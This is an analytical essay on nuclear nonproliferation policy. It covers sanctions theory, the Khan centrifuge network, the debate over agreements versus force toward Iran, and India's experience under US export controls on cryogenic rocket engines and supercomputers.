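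Pakistan is the hardest of the four for Miller to explain, because it did rely on American aid. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, Washington needed Pakistan's help, so it set the nuclear issue aside and sent military aid. The historian Jayita Sarkar, the fourth reviewer, lists this among many exceptions. In another, President Carter used waivers to keep supplying India with nuclear fuel after a strict law passed in 1978. She concludes that the United States applied its policy selectively, whatever the laws required. Miller answers that Washington still threatened and punished far more often after 1964 than before.

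A recent book edited by Armend Bekaj and Peter Wallensteen calls the American effort to stop Pakistan "erratic and dysfunctional". The book concludes that threats against Pakistan were credible only when other powers agreed, since China was sometimes willing to help Pakistan, according to Davenport's (2025) review, *Making Sanctions More Effective*.

A better offer might also have changed Pakistan's course. In 1974 its prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, said that a Pakistan satisfied with its conventional weapons would not "hazard our economic future" on a nuclear programme (quoted in Debs and Monteiro). He may have said this partly to get arms, but Miller accepts that something more valuable, such as a stronger formal alliance, might have worked.

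### A threat that is losing value

Five years after his article on the success of sanctions, Miller warned that they were losing their power to deter. In *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019), an essay for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, he argues that for the threat to work, a government must believe that the United States will impose sanctions, expect them to do it more harm than the bomb would do good, and trust that it can avoid them by not pursuing the bomb. He thinks the United States has badly damaged that trust.

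Iraq dismantled its weapons programmes after the 1991 war but remained under severe sanctions, and the United States invaded it in 2003. Libya gave up its programme in 2003, and eight years later a NATO air campaign helped overthrow its ruler, Muammar Qaddafi. In 2018 the United States left the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran and restored sanctions, even though Iran was complying. Miller also cites the American decision to abandon a 1994 deal that had frozen North Korea's plutonium production, though North Korea had by then secretly begun enriching uranium.

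In the made-up example, a penalty of 10 deters a government only because it can avoid the penalty by not building the bomb. If it expects the penalty either way, the penalty no longer affects its choice, and the bomb is still worth 5. Miller proposes consulting Congress more closely, so that the next president is less likely to undo a deal, and making sure that sanctions relief arrives quickly. He also suggests putting the nuclear issue ahead of other disputes, because a government has little reason to settle any single dispute if it must settle them all to get relief.

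By 2024 he had more reasons for concern. Countries were learning to evade sanctions and rely less on the dollar, and great-power rivalry was likely to block UN Security Council action. He still expected the United States to be able to restrain Japan and South Korea, because its influence over them comes from defending them. He was more worried about Iran, where American influence depends on causing economic pain and credibly promising to end it.

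He also thought that Iran's leaders might cross the line because they believed the United States and Israel lacked the will or the means to go to war over it. Both countries attacked Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. RAND's *Raising Costs to Nuclear Proliferators* (2025) reports the argument that harsher penalties, including military ones, help to deter others. Kelly (2025), in *Israel's Air Campaign against Iran Is Exactly Why N Korea Built Nukes*, argues instead that hostile small states will conclude that they should "sprint for nukes" before anyone can bomb them.

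### The Khan network in four stages

Montgomery argues that a nuclear programme can stall at any stage in the spread of a technology, whether or not its government fears punishment. He notes that states passed on sensitive nuclear technology, such as enrichment equipment or weapon designs, at least fourteen times between 1958 and 2002, with limited success. To explain why, he divides the spread into four stages. In diffusion, a new user gets access to the technology. In adoption, the user puts it into production or wide use. Integration means changing existing systems to work with it, and stabilisation covers other states' efforts to contain or reverse its spread.

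Khan's smuggling network sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Customers could apparently skip years of research by buying the results, so this should have been the easiest way for the technology to spread successfully.

The first stage, diffusion, partly worked. Pakistan had Khan's drawings, and his later customers received incomplete plans along with used and broken parts. Nobody received the original designers' tacit knowledge. The drawings did not show why the designers had chosen certain materials or how they had set the dimensions and tolerances, so an engineer who had to substitute a different metal would have had little idea which measurements to change.

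Adopting the design was harder because Pakistan's industry could not easily make such a complicated machine, and the programme came to rely on purchases abroad. Iran and Libya acquired the same awkward design with even less industrial capacity. Khan later said that both countries lacked the industrial base, skilled workers and "technical know-how" for the job. He had an interest in playing down what he had sold, but their slow progress supports his claim.

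Integration depended on how well each government ran its programme and how much it wanted the result. Pakistan hardly supervised Khan. Iran recognised that its first centrifuge was poorly designed but could not test a new design until 2009. Libya was slow to make its own parts and may have wanted the programme largely as something to bargain away.

The last stage gave other governments a chance to intervene. Khan's customers used the same parts, so an intelligence agency that knew what one programme was buying knew what to look for in the others. By 2000 American and British agencies knew that Khan was shipping equipment to Libya. In 2003 they tracked a consignment from the factory to a German-owned ship, the *BBC China*, and intercepted the ship. They had let the network run until it seemed dangerous, then shut it down. Its exposure revealed much about the customers' plans, and knowledge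 of the centrifuges helped the makers of Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged those in Iran.

Montgomery concludes that the spread of centrifuges was, on balance, a "nonproliferation success". Export controls deserve part of the credit because they made the parts hard to buy openly. If anyone could have ordered the parts from a catalogue, the agencies would have learned much less from an order. A control can therefore be useful even when buyers evade it, if someone is monitoring the routes they use.

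### What a slow programme is worth

But Pakistan's bomb programme, which used Khan's centrifuges, still gave it a weapons capability by the late 1980s, by Miller's dating. The political scientist Christine Fair argues that Pakistan was already a covert nuclear power perhaps as early as 1979. That seems early for a country that first enriched uranium around 1980, but even a date in the late 1980s means that all the obstacles Montgomery describes held Pakistan up for less than two decades.

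North Korea fits Montgomery's argument least well. It chose a better Pakistani centrifuge, the P-2, and was probably making the parts at home by 2009. Before that, it had ordered aluminium tubes whose size was a clue to the programme, and Montgomery thinks other governments could have constrained the programme if they had handled that clue better. He points out that North Korea's first test, in 2006, used plutonium, so Khan did not speed up its first bomb. The centrifuges have no doubt enlarged its stockpile since. The network thus helped most where the buyer could soon manage without it, and a country that makes its own parts places fewer orders that others can trace.

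Purchases can also mislead. Before the 2003 war, Iraq ordered aluminium tubes that resembled centrifuge parts but were for rockets. Other signs may help detection once the imports stop. Montgomery believes heat from the building probably revealed North Korea's secret enrichment site at Kangson, although Wood and colleagues thought infrared cameras could not distinguish a centrifuge plant from other buildings. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) argues that AI tools are reducing the visible traces of a weapons programme. Montgomery expects new technology to make little net difference, since inspectors and intelligence agencies can use it too.

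Defenders of controls can also count it as a success if a state can build only poor centrifuges. A first bomb takes about 4,800 separative work units, so a plant with 1,000 centrifuges that each produce one unit a year would need almost five years. If each produced five units, the plant would need less than one year. Controls that limit a state to the weaker centrifuge could therefore give diplomats about four more years. This advantage lasts only while the state has few centrifuges, since 5,000 weak ones do the work of 1,000 good ones. Weak centrifuges may also be good enough for a government that wants only a handful of bombs to deter an invasion.

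Denial also may not have caused Pakistan's trouble. If Kemp is right that Khan's drawings diverted Pakistan from a quicker design of its own, the leak slowed it down, and better-kept secrets might have let it finish sooner. Defenders of controls can answer that the proper comparison is with buying a complete plant with foreign engineers to run it, which would have been a faster way to a bomb than either of Pakistan's centrifuges. Miller notes that European countries exported enrichment or reprocessing technology to Israel, Japan, Pakistan, Taiwan, Iraq, Brazil and Egypt before 1980, but he finds no clear case of a European government sponsoring such a transfer since.

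Montgomery himself asks whether selling might sometimes restrain a buyer more than refusing does. A refusal shows that the item matters and gives the buyer a reason to learn to make it. Sales can make the buyer depend on the seller, discourage production at home and allow monitoring or sabotage. This approach requires a buyer who values the relationship. In *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel-Making*, Cleary finds that states are most likely to give up enrichment and reprocessing if they regard their ties with the United States as vital and believe that making their own fuel would endanger those ties.

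## The views that agreements or force must take over

Cleary's condition does not fit Iran, whose leaders have treated the United States as an enemy since 1979. Iran makes its own centrifuges, so suppliers have little left to withhold, and sanctions have not ended its programme. Some analysts want to offer Iran sanctions relief and security in return for limits that inspectors can check. Others want to destroy its capability, or keep it under threat of attack. Both groups argue mostly about Iran because it is the only one of the four countries with the capability and no known bomb. Their dispute intensified when the United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. That June, the Islamabad memorandum, a preliminary deal to stop the fighting, allowed sixty days to negotiate nuclear limits.

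### Time, visibility and a reason to stay

The case for agreements starts from the nuclear knowledge Iran already has. Davenport (2026) argues in *The U.S.-Iran MOU Is a Welcome Step* that Iran has learned enough since 2018 to return quickly to the threshold of a bomb, even if a deal dismantled all its enrichment plants. Matthew Bunn, a Harvard specialist in nuclear security, writes in *Iran's nuclear materials and equipment remain a danger in an active war zone* that this knowledge "cannot be bombed away". An agreement cannot remove it either, but it can lengthen the time Iran would need to make a bomb, let inspectors see whether Iran has started, and give its leaders a reason not to.

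The time needed to make enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb depends heavily on the stock of enriched uranium. Before the strikes of June 2025, Iran had about 440 kilograms enriched to 60 percent. By the standard formula, making one bomb's worth from that stock takes fewer than 60 separative work units if the plant leaves 20 percent uranium-235 in its waste. Starting from natural uranium takes 4,800. A hundred centrifuges producing five units a year each would need about six weeks to do the 60 units of work. Bunn estimates "a few weeks" for a hundred machines. He adds that enriching uranium to 5 percent takes two-thirds of the work needed to reach weapons grade. If Iran diluted its stock to that level, the same hundred centrifuges would need more than two years.

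Dilution leaves the centrifuges in place, though, and a plant with thousands of them could re-enrich the uranium in weeks. Daryl Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, therefore argues in *Trump's $100 Billion Iran War Mistake* (2026) that Iran should also suspend enrichment for 10 to 15 years and accept limits on making and developing centrifuges, on its low-enriched uranium and possibly on its mines. After the suspension, Iran could enrich only to reactor grade, and only if it showed a practical need for the fuel.

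Inspectors would have to look well beyond the declared plants, because a state that can make centrifuges can also hide some. The Arms Control Association's *The U.S. War on Iran* (2026) notes that the IAEA lost track of Iran's centrifuge production in 2021. Iran could have made more centrifuges between then and the 2025 strikes than inspectors ever saw installed. Davenport wants Iran to apply the Additional Protocol and answer requests for access by fixed deadlines, which would make stalling harder. Davenport considers the American demand for "anywhere, anytime" inspections unnecessary and doubts that any state would accept it. Kimball also wants to restore Code 3.1, which requires a government to give the IAEA preliminary designs for a nuclear plant as soon as it decides to build one.

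The hardest part is giving a country a reason to stay. Two days before the second war, Kimball (2026) proposed in *Trump's Chaotic and Reckless Iran Nuclear Policy* that the United States ease some sanctions, recognise Iran's right to peaceful nuclear energy and eventually accept limited enrichment in a consortium with the Gulf states. The United States would also promise not to attack Iran or support Israeli attacks on it, as long as Iran and its allied militias left Israel alone and inspectors could do their work. The proposal depends on trust that Miller thinks Washington has damaged, because Iran would give up enriched uranium early and then rely on later American presidents to keep the American promises.

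### Destroying the capability or threatening it

Israel's policy of using force against its enemies' nuclear programmes dates from 1981, when its aircraft destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor. Prime Minister Menachem Begin said afterwards, "We shall not allow any enemy to develop weapons of mass destruction." *Why Israel's security doctrine won't help it achieve strategic stability* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2025) traces the policy from Begin's statement to the attacks on Iran.

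The Israeli government regards Iran's intentions as settled. In a letter forwarded by its UN ambassador, Danny Danon, Foreign Minister Gideon Sa'ar cited Iranian threats to annihilate Israel, called the first campaign "a measure of last resort" after diplomacy had failed, and said that Iran had recently sped up secret work on a weapon (*Identical letters dated 17 June 2025*, 2025). At the Conference on Disarmament, the UN-backed negotiating forum in Geneva, Ambassador Daniel Meron accused Iran of negotiating in bad faith to gain time (*Statement by Ambassador Daniel Meron at the plenary*). If Israel is right, an agreement that lets Iran keep its enrichment plants fails even while Iran complies with it. Yossi Kuperwasser, a retired Israeli general who advised on the 2015 negotiations, describes the goal as "denying Iran the capability to produce nuclear weapons", a stricter aim than stopping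 it from building one. He thinks the 2026 war brought that goal closer.

The American position has varied more. The official legal case in the Jewish Virtual Library's *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026) describes the war's nuclear aim as ensuring that Iran "will never have nuclear weapons", and justifies the attack as defence of Israel and the United States. In April 2026 President Trump rejected a proposed twenty-year halt to enrichment. "I don't like the 20 years," he said, according to *Nuclear proliferation*, a page by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank that favours pressure on Iran. By June an American official was suggesting a halt of several years, which Davenport welcomed.

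Supporters of force answer the point about knowledge by arguing that a bomb programme is a chain of plants and people, and an attacker needs to break only some of the links. David Albright, a physicist who inspected Iraq's programme in 1996, runs the Institute for Science and International Security in Washington. He and Faragasso judged in *Post-Attack Assessment of the First 12 Days of Israeli and U.S. Strikes* that the June 2025 attacks had "effectively destroyed" Iran's enrichment programme. They particularly stressed the loss of a plant at Isfahan that turned enriched uranium into metal. Without it, Iran could have weapons-grade gas but no bomb core, and building a replacement in secret would be slow and risky.

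Israel also tried to eliminate Iran's knowledge of how to build a weapon. Netanyahu (2025), in *Historic Victory Achieved in 12 Days of Operation Rising Lion*, said that Israel had killed the leading scientists, "those who held the knowledge", and struck the archive of Iran's weapons work. Albright explained the killings similarly in the JNS interview *Ensuring Iran never gets the bomb*. The Israelis threatened other scientists by text message, making weapons work dangerous for anyone who might replace those killed.

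Few supporters of force expect one attack to be enough. Netanyahu promised to strike any attempt to rebuild, and his defence minister, Israel Katz, ordered an "enforcement plan" to keep control of the air over Tehran, as Dawn's *Israel minister says army will ensure Iran cannot threaten country again* reports. John Bolton, a former US ambassador to the UN, argues in *Trump's Work in Iran Has Only Begun* that delaying the means of production amounts to "nuclear weapons denied, albeit temporarily". He would extend the delay by watching Iran continuously and bombing again when necessary.

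The Institute does want an agreement, but on a victor's terms. Iran would end enrichment, surrender its enriched uranium, destroy its remaining centrifuges and dismantle its weapons facilities, all under IAEA verification. Albright and Faragasso would write the deal as a ceasefire so that Israel could attack promptly after a violation. Kimball's offer of safety from attack also depends on Iran's compliance, so the two proposals are closer than their language suggests. They differ on whether Iran may ever enrich again and how much it gets in return.

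### What each side holds against the other

Critics of agreements object most to what a deal leaves in place. An opinion article in The Jerusalem Post criticizes the 2015 agreement, the JCPOA, for having "legitimized enrichment". Some of its limits were also temporary, and FDD's *Iran's Nuclear Enrichment Progress* shows several expiring between 2029 and 2031. Iran could therefore collect the sanctions relief, wait for the limits to expire, and end up with a bigger programme that other countries had no agreed grounds to oppose. Shay Khatiri argues in the Middle East Forum's *Is It True That Iran's Nuclear Knowledge Can't Be Bombed Away?* that Saudi Arabia and Egypt would not trust Iran to show restraint while it enriched uranium, and would probably start their own programmes.

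Davenport replies that demanding a permanent ban "would only drive Iran from the negotiating table". If so, the realistic alternative to an expiring limit may be no agreed limit. Eric Brewer of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington security organisation, argued similarly at a discussion summarised by Thorpe. He said the United States may have lost a deal that was "less than perfect but still acceptable" by chasing a perfect one for about ten years. Bunn blames the American withdrawal in 2018, which freed Iran to make highly enriched uranium, rather than the deal itself. That is a fair defence of the terms, but it also implies that an inspected agreement can collapse because the other side leaves.

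Vague wording can also cause an agreement to fail. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a dispute over terms ended Iran's 2003 agreement with European governments in less than a year, and the Islamabad memorandum has the same weakness. Iran promised to maintain the "status quo" of its nuclear programme, but the memorandum does not define the term. Iran could dig out buried uranium and call the work environmental clean-up, while the United States could call it a violation.

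Kimball and Bunn argue against force, saying that bombing makes the attackers lose sight of Iran's nuclear programme and gives its leaders a stronger reason to want a weapon. Iran has kept inspectors out of the bombed sites since June 2025, and Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* that Iran's highly enriched uranium was still unaccounted for in November 2026. Albright's institute describes a "near-total" loss of monitoring in *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring and NPT Safeguards Reports* (2026). This is a problem for the institute's proposal, because a threat to punish violations works only if somebody can detect them. Christine Wormuth, who heads NTI, expects Iran to work more quietly from now on.

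Other countries' motives may change too. In April 2026 Trump threatened to destroy Iran's "civilization". In *Taking a sledgehammer to the nuclear nonproliferation regime*, von Hippel and Mousavian (2026) respond that any country facing such a threat would want its own nuclear deterrent. Mousavian is a former Iranian nuclear negotiator, so he is not neutral, but Israeli and American critics of the war share this worry.

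Supporters of force answer that the physical damage matters more than Iran's mood. Albright told the Washington Post that anyone who thinks Iran came out of the war stronger must be "delirious", according to Iran International's *Top nuclear expert rejects claim Iran emerged stronger from war* (2026). Bolton says missing some targets is no reason to have spared the rest. Khatiri argues that secret sites do not favour diplomacy either, because governments can bomb any site they know about, and Iran is unlikely to reveal the others in negotiations. His argument overlooks the Additional Protocol, which is meant to help inspectors find such sites.

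Khatiri's stronger argument is that surviving knowledge does not prove that diplomacy works. Because it survives, neither agreements nor force can permanently remove Iran's ability to rebuild, so inspectors and air forces both have to keep watching for as long as that ability lasts. Albright accepts this for his own side. He told JNS that "you just can't walk away," recalling that after the Osirak raid Iraq built a large secret weapons programme that Israel and the United States mostly missed.

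Some supporters of force conclude that the government must be removed. Bolton recalls that Saddam Hussein kept about 3,000 nuclear specialists on his payroll after 1991, and considers their expertise alone a compelling argument for overthrowing Saddam. Nephew, a former American envoy on Iran, also doubts that airstrikes alone can keep Iran from a bomb. He sees only two ways to end the danger, a deal or the regime's collapse, and finds both unpalatable. Killing scientists is unlikely to end it either. Bunn (2026) writes in *Managing the Dangers of Iran's Remaining Nuclear Capabilities* that thousands of people have worked on the program over decades, far more than any campaign has killed.

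So the dispute is less about centrifuges than about how Iran's leaders react to attack. If they conclude that rebuilding will only bring more bombing, the threat of it can hold them to strict limits with few concessions in return. But if they conclude that only a nuclear weapon will stop the bombing, each strike gives them more reason to want one, even though it also makes one harder to build.

### Where the four views part

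Kemp emphasises motives, Miller and Montgomery defend controls and penalties, and others argue for agreements or for force. These views lead to different expectations on six questions.

1. **How much time did denial buy?** Montgomery gives export controls more credit for slowing centrifuge programmes than Kemp does. A long delay gives diplomacy a chance to work, but a delay of a year or two gives it very little.
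2. **Does acceptance restrain a state that already has the bomb?** Trade and recognition might give such a state something to lose. They might also teach others that the penalties end if they hold out long enough, which would weaken the deterrent Miller describes.
3. **What does leaving the treaty cost?** Miller's threat and Kimball's incentives both assume that a government loses a good deal by walking out. North Korea left after its 1994 deal with the United States broke down, and its losses since then are a measure of that cost.
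4. **Does an inspected agreement hold a capable state?** Its supporters need Iran to have kept to the limits while it was receiving the benefits, and inspectors to have been able to tell. Its critics expect cheating, or patient compliance until the limits expire.
5. **Does force restore restraint?** Satellites can show wrecked plants, but confirming that Iran could rebuild them and chose not to is much harder without inspectors.
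6. **Does a treaty behind the controls matter?** Missiles have no equivalent of the NPT, so if the treaty does much of the work, they should have spread more freely once states could build their own.

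## How much time did denial buy?

There is no good estimate of how fast Pakistan would have built its centrifuges if suppliers had sold to it freely. Two Indian cases are easier to measure because the record includes forecasts, prices and test results. The United States limited India's purchases of supercomputers from the late 1980s, and in the early 1990s it stopped Russia from teaching India to make an advanced rocket engine. India eventually built both itself.

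### India's cryogenic engine

A cryogenic engine burns liquid hydrogen and liquid oxygen, which must be kept below minus 253 and minus 183 degrees Celsius. It gets more thrust from each kilogram of propellant than other engines do, so it suits the upper stage of a rocket that carries heavy satellites to high orbits. The Indian Space Research Organisation (ISRO) wanted one for its Geosynchronous Satellite Launch Vehicle (GSLV), which was meant to launch communications satellites of about two tonnes.

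ISRO had earlier chances to develop a cryogenic engine. According to the Indian news magazine Frontline, ISRO closed its first cryogenic project in the mid-1970s and turned down a French company's offer to transfer an engine design for 10 million rupees. In 1983 a study team recommended that ISRO build its own engine, and ISRO tested a small one around 1987. It then decided to import the technology because it expected development to take about 15 years from scratch and about six with imported technology.

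Japan would not sell India the engine, talks with the United States failed, and France now asked for 10 billion rupees, a thousand times its earlier price. In January 1991 the Soviet company Glavkosmos agreed to supply two finished rocket stages, and the technology to make more, for less than a quarter of France's new price. The deal clearly broke the MTCR's rules, because the engine's total impulse (thrust multiplied by burning time) was about fifty times the limit. ISRO official S. Chandrashekhar warned that American sanctions were inevitable and that the Soviet Union was too weak to resist them. He later said that nobody at ISRO would listen, as The Week recounts.

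The United States imposed the sanctions on 11 May 1992, banning trade and government contracts with both organisations for two years. India said the engines were for satellites. State Department spokesman Richard Boucher replied, "There's no way to draw the line between peaceful and non-peaceful purposes" (Scherr (1992), in *Missile Technology Sale Draws US Sanctions*). Washington also offered Russia, which had inherited the contract, $400 million of work on the International Space Station and access to the commercial launch market. In July 1993 Russia told India that it could not transfer the technology. Under a revised contract, Russia delivered seven finished stages that India could fly, but India had to learn to make the cryogenic engines itself.

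ISRO started its own engine project in April 1994. The first engine blew up on the test stand. An Indian engine first flew on 15 April 2010 and failed seconds after ignition. The next attempt, on 5 January 2014, succeeded. The table compares that date with ISRO's forecasts, including two from 1993 that The Hindu reported.

| Forecast | Expected date | Delay until January 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Six years from the 1991 contract, with imported technology | January 1997 | 17 years |
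| Fifteen years from the 1991 contract, without it | January 2006 | 8 years |
| Fifteen years from the start of the Indian project | April 2009 | 4¾ years |
| ISRO's chairman in July 1993: about four years | Mid-1997 | 16½ years |
| ISRO's engineers in 1993, speaking privately: ten years | Mid-2003 | 10½ years |

### Where the seventeen years went

ISRO expected to lose nine of the 17 years without foreign technology, based on the difference between its two original forecasts. Three and a quarter years passed between the Soviet contract and the start of the Indian project. The Indian engine then took one year longer than the 15-year forecast to reach its first flight. The remaining three and three-quarter years passed between that flight, which failed, and the successful one.

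American pressure caused most of the wait between the contract and the Indian project, but ISRO shares the blame because it ignored the warning. It is harder to judge how far denial caused the technical failures. In the 2010 flight, a booster pump that fed liquid hydrogen to the engine stopped almost at once. S. Ramakrishnan, who took over ISRO's propulsion centre soon afterwards, said in Frontline's *Will be able to repeat the success* (2014) that the Russians had "flatly refused" to explain certain critical parts, including the booster pump. He thought copying a design without knowing the reasons behind it was harder than developing one's own. Denial may therefore have contributed to the failure, though nobody has shown that a Russian explanation would have prevented it. In August 2013 a fuel tank in a different stage of the rocket leaked, which delayed the launch by more than four months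 but clearly had nothing to do with denial.

Some Indians blame the cryogenic engine's delay on a domestic scandal. Police arrested Nambi Narayanan, who had headed ISRO's cryogenic division, on false spying charges in November 1994. He believes the case was an international conspiracy to delay the engine by at least two years, according to Solar Daily's *A false case that delayed India's cryogenic project* (2012). In Onmanorama's *Nambi Narayanan had no role developing cryogenic engine say fellow scientists* (2022), former colleagues say that the case caused no delay, that another engineer had led the early work and that Narayanan had no part in developing the engine. The colleagues have their own credit to protect, but Narayanan's figure is the delay he thinks the plotters wanted, not a measured loss. A two-year loss would explain only a small part of the delay.

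India also had a good deal of help. Russian documents arrived before the transfer stopped, and ISRO's engineers used them to draw up an engine identical to the Russian one. They also gained practice by preparing the Russian stages for launch. A complete refusal might have delayed India longer. However, the Russian design burned its fuel in two steps, which made it efficient but complicated. ISRO chose a simpler cycle for its next engine, the CE-20, according to The Wire's *Why ISRO's New Engine and Mk III Rocket Are Reasons to Forget*. As with Khan's centrifuge drawings, the borrowed design may have saved less time than intended.

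The six-year forecast was probably too optimistic. The Russian engine had never flown, and the finished stages turned out heavier and less efficient than promised. On its first flight, in April 2001, the GSLV carried a satellite of 1.5 tonnes instead of the planned 2.5. If an engine built with full Russian help would not have been ready until the rocket was, denial delayed the Indian engine's first flight by nine years and its first success by almost thirteen. That range is a more cautious estimate of the delay than seventeen years, but it may be slightly low, because late Russian deliveries could have held up the rocket itself.

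This was a long delay, but it mostly affected satellites. In the meantime, India paid foreign companies to launch its two-tonne communications satellites. India already had a long-range missile, the Agni, and no country has fielded a missile with a cryogenic engine, because loading the super-cold fuel takes too long. American officials worried more about what else India would learn from the technology, such as how to join rocket stages together, but the 1993 settlement still left India with seven Russian stages to practise on.

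### The Cray and the PARAM

The supercomputer case unfolded over a much shorter period. India wanted a Cray XMP-24, made by the leading American supercomputer company, but the United States would release only the smaller XMP-14. In November 1987 the Indian government told parliament that the smaller machine used identical processors and met India's needs (Rajya Sabha's *Written Answers to Questions* (1987)). A weather centre in New Delhi got the XMP-14 under strict conditions and American guard. The United States also delayed a second Cray, a $10 million machine for the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore, with a two-year argument over safeguards. India gave up on that machine in December 1992.

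By then India had its own supercomputer. In 1988 the government founded the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC), which produced the first PARAM within three years. C-DAC could not make fast processors, so it linked many ordinary imported ones and divided each calculation among them. The PARAM 8600 of 1992 had a peak speed of 1.5 billion operations a second with 64 processors (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, *Building on the Basics*, 1995).

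The PARAM had a much higher peak speed than the Cray that India had agreed to buy, and a much lower price. *Cray Deal a Casualty of Atomic Weapon Fears* (Auerbach, 1993) reported that the latest PARAM was 28 times as powerful as that Cray, though far less powerful than Cray's best. It cost about $350,000. Developing the first PARAM cost more than buying an advanced Cray. Down To Earth's *High tech competition* (1993) puts the first PARAM at 370 million rupees and 300 person-years of work, and an advanced Cray at up to 300 million rupees. After that, India could make more PARAMs cheaply.

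Peak speed is the speed a machine would reach if every processor were busy all the time. If a tenth of a calculation has to run one step after another, 64 processors will finish it less than nine times as fast as one would, because 63 of them sit idle during that tenth. Programmers can often reduce the problem by reorganising the work, but that takes time and skill, and programs written for a Cray did not run well on a PARAM until they had been reorganised.

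Martin and Raghuram's *Fray over Cray* reports a dispute over how much this mattered. Engineers moved a weather-forecasting program from the Cray in New Delhi to the PARAM and two other Indian machines. Lokesh Bhasin, who had worked on the PARAM version but by then worked for Cray's parent company, said the version's results were inexact and its performance unstable. C-DAC's director, V. P. Bhatkar, answered that the program was designed for a Cray and that the PARAM had still met the test's targets. The Bhabha Atomic Research Centre, India's main nuclear laboratory, had less at stake in the dispute. It had built its own parallel computers but planned to buy a Cray once the United States relaxed its controls, because the laboratory's machines would need modifying for some high-speed work.

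So denial delayed India's access to computers with high peak speeds by about four years, from the refusal of the XMP-24 to the first PARAM. It delayed convenient, dependable computing for longer, perhaps until American companies could sell India advanced machines again in the mid-1990s.

Auerbach's article quotes people who drew opposite lessons from this. Lisa Kjaer, a Cray official, said the American government had "essentially created competition" for its own computer industry. By 1993 C-DAC had sold 14 PARAMs, some of them to universities in Canada, Britain and Germany. Gary Milhollin, who directed the Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control, thought India's need to build its own machine "vindicates our policy". He argued that a country's ability to make a pistol is no reason to sell it an assault rifle.

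Milhollin's argument depends on how much a better computer would have helped India develop nuclear weapons. A US Department of Energy study in 1998, after India's and Pakistan's nuclear tests that May, found that personal computers were adequate for the simple bombs a new nuclear state could make. Faster machines help more once a state has test data to check its calculations against. India had little such data before 1998, so a Cray would probably not have made much difference to its first bombs. Milhollin's case is stronger for later designs, which a Cray could have helped India improve.

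Milhollin's comparison also leaves out a drawback for Washington, which is that nobody could stop Indian engineers from using the home-made PARAMs for military work. Guards on the New Delhi Cray turned away engineers who wanted to run calculations for a fighter aircraft and for missiles, according to an Indian press report that Auerbach cites. Refusing India a second Cray gained some time, but American officials lost the chance to monitor how that machine was used, a point Cray's managers stressed at the time.

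### Foreign availability and moving thresholds

Controls on computers had to keep changing because ordinary computers were catching up with the restricted ones. American officials disagreed about how to tell when a control had become useless. The Export Administration Act of 1979 uses a test called foreign availability, which a product passes if restricted countries can get something comparable outside the United States, without restriction and in large enough quantities to make the control ineffective. A country's ability to build a few machines of its own is not enough to pass this test.

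By this test, controls were still working in 1998. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found in *Export Controls* (1998) that American manufacturers had lost no sales to foreign competitors in countries such as India and China. Japan and Germany, which also made fast computers, had similar controls. GAO considered the PARAM a limited machine, built in small numbers with American processors. The Commerce Department argued that the test was out of date because so many computers were in use around the world that governments could not keep track of them, whoever had made them.

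Commerce and the Defense Department had asked Goodman and his colleagues at Stanford to find a better way of setting the limits. They measured speed in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second, and looked for a threshold between two bounds:

- The lower bound is the speed of the fastest computer that restricted countries can already build or obtain despite controls. Small machines are hard to control when dealers sell thousands of them and owners can add processors later.
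- The upper bound is the speed needed for the least demanding important military use that still lies above the lower bound.

In mid-1995 Goodman and colleagues put the lower bound at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS. One group of military uses began at about 7,000 MTOPS and another at about 10,000, so a threshold just below 7,000 would have covered both without wasting effort on computers that anyone could get. But Goodman and colleagues expected the lower bound to pass 16,000 before 2000. After that, controls could no longer keep anyone from getting computers powerful enough for either group of uses, and new, more demanding military uses would be needed to justify the policy.

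The government raised its thresholds quickly, as *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) shows. Exporters needed a licence for computers above 195 MTOPS in 1992 and above 1,500 in 1994. From 1996, civilian buyers in India, Pakistan, China and Russia could get computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS without a licence, and military and weapons users there could get up to 2,000. By 2002 the threshold for these countries was 190,000, nearly a thousand times the 1992 level. In 2004 a typical new desktop computer ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, at least thirty times the 1992 threshold for a supercomputer.

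Thresholds that rise in this way can keep a country a few years behind the best computers for as long as the best keep improving, though they cannot permanently deny it any given computer. Rising thresholds would not work for basic centrifuges, because a 1960 design is still good enough. For computers, each year's delay matters only if newer machines can do something important that older ones cannot.

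A companion GAO report, also titled *Export Controls* (1998), found that the Stanford researchers had no empirical evidence that computers below their lower bound were uncontrollable, and had not estimated what controlling them would cost. Officials could not explain why they had set the military limit at 2,000 MTOPS if everything below 4,000 was supposedly uncontrollable. No one had assessed what the restricted countries would do with faster machines. After the 1996 change, exporters illegally sent 17 computers to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. The Stanford researchers' 1998 follow-up, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, concluded that controls were still viable but much weaker than before.

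American exports helped to raise the lower bound. India's PARAM 10000 of 1998 used processors from the American company Sun Microsystems. The processors left the United States in mid-January, weeks before the limit for India fell from 7,000 to 2,000 MTOPS, according to Outlook India's *100,000,000,000 Barks And Bytes*. C-DAC, which built the machine, could do so without a domestic chip industry only because it could buy the chips, whereas today's controls on China cover the chips themselves.

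### Why delay is hard to measure

Any estimate of delay compares what happened with what would have happened if the sale had gone through, and usually the only evidence for the latter is forecasts. Those forecasts can reflect the interests of the people making them. ISRO used its figures of 15 and six years to justify importing, so it had reason to exaggerate the difference. Its chairman promised an engine in four years just after the Russian deal collapsed, when he had reason to sound confident.

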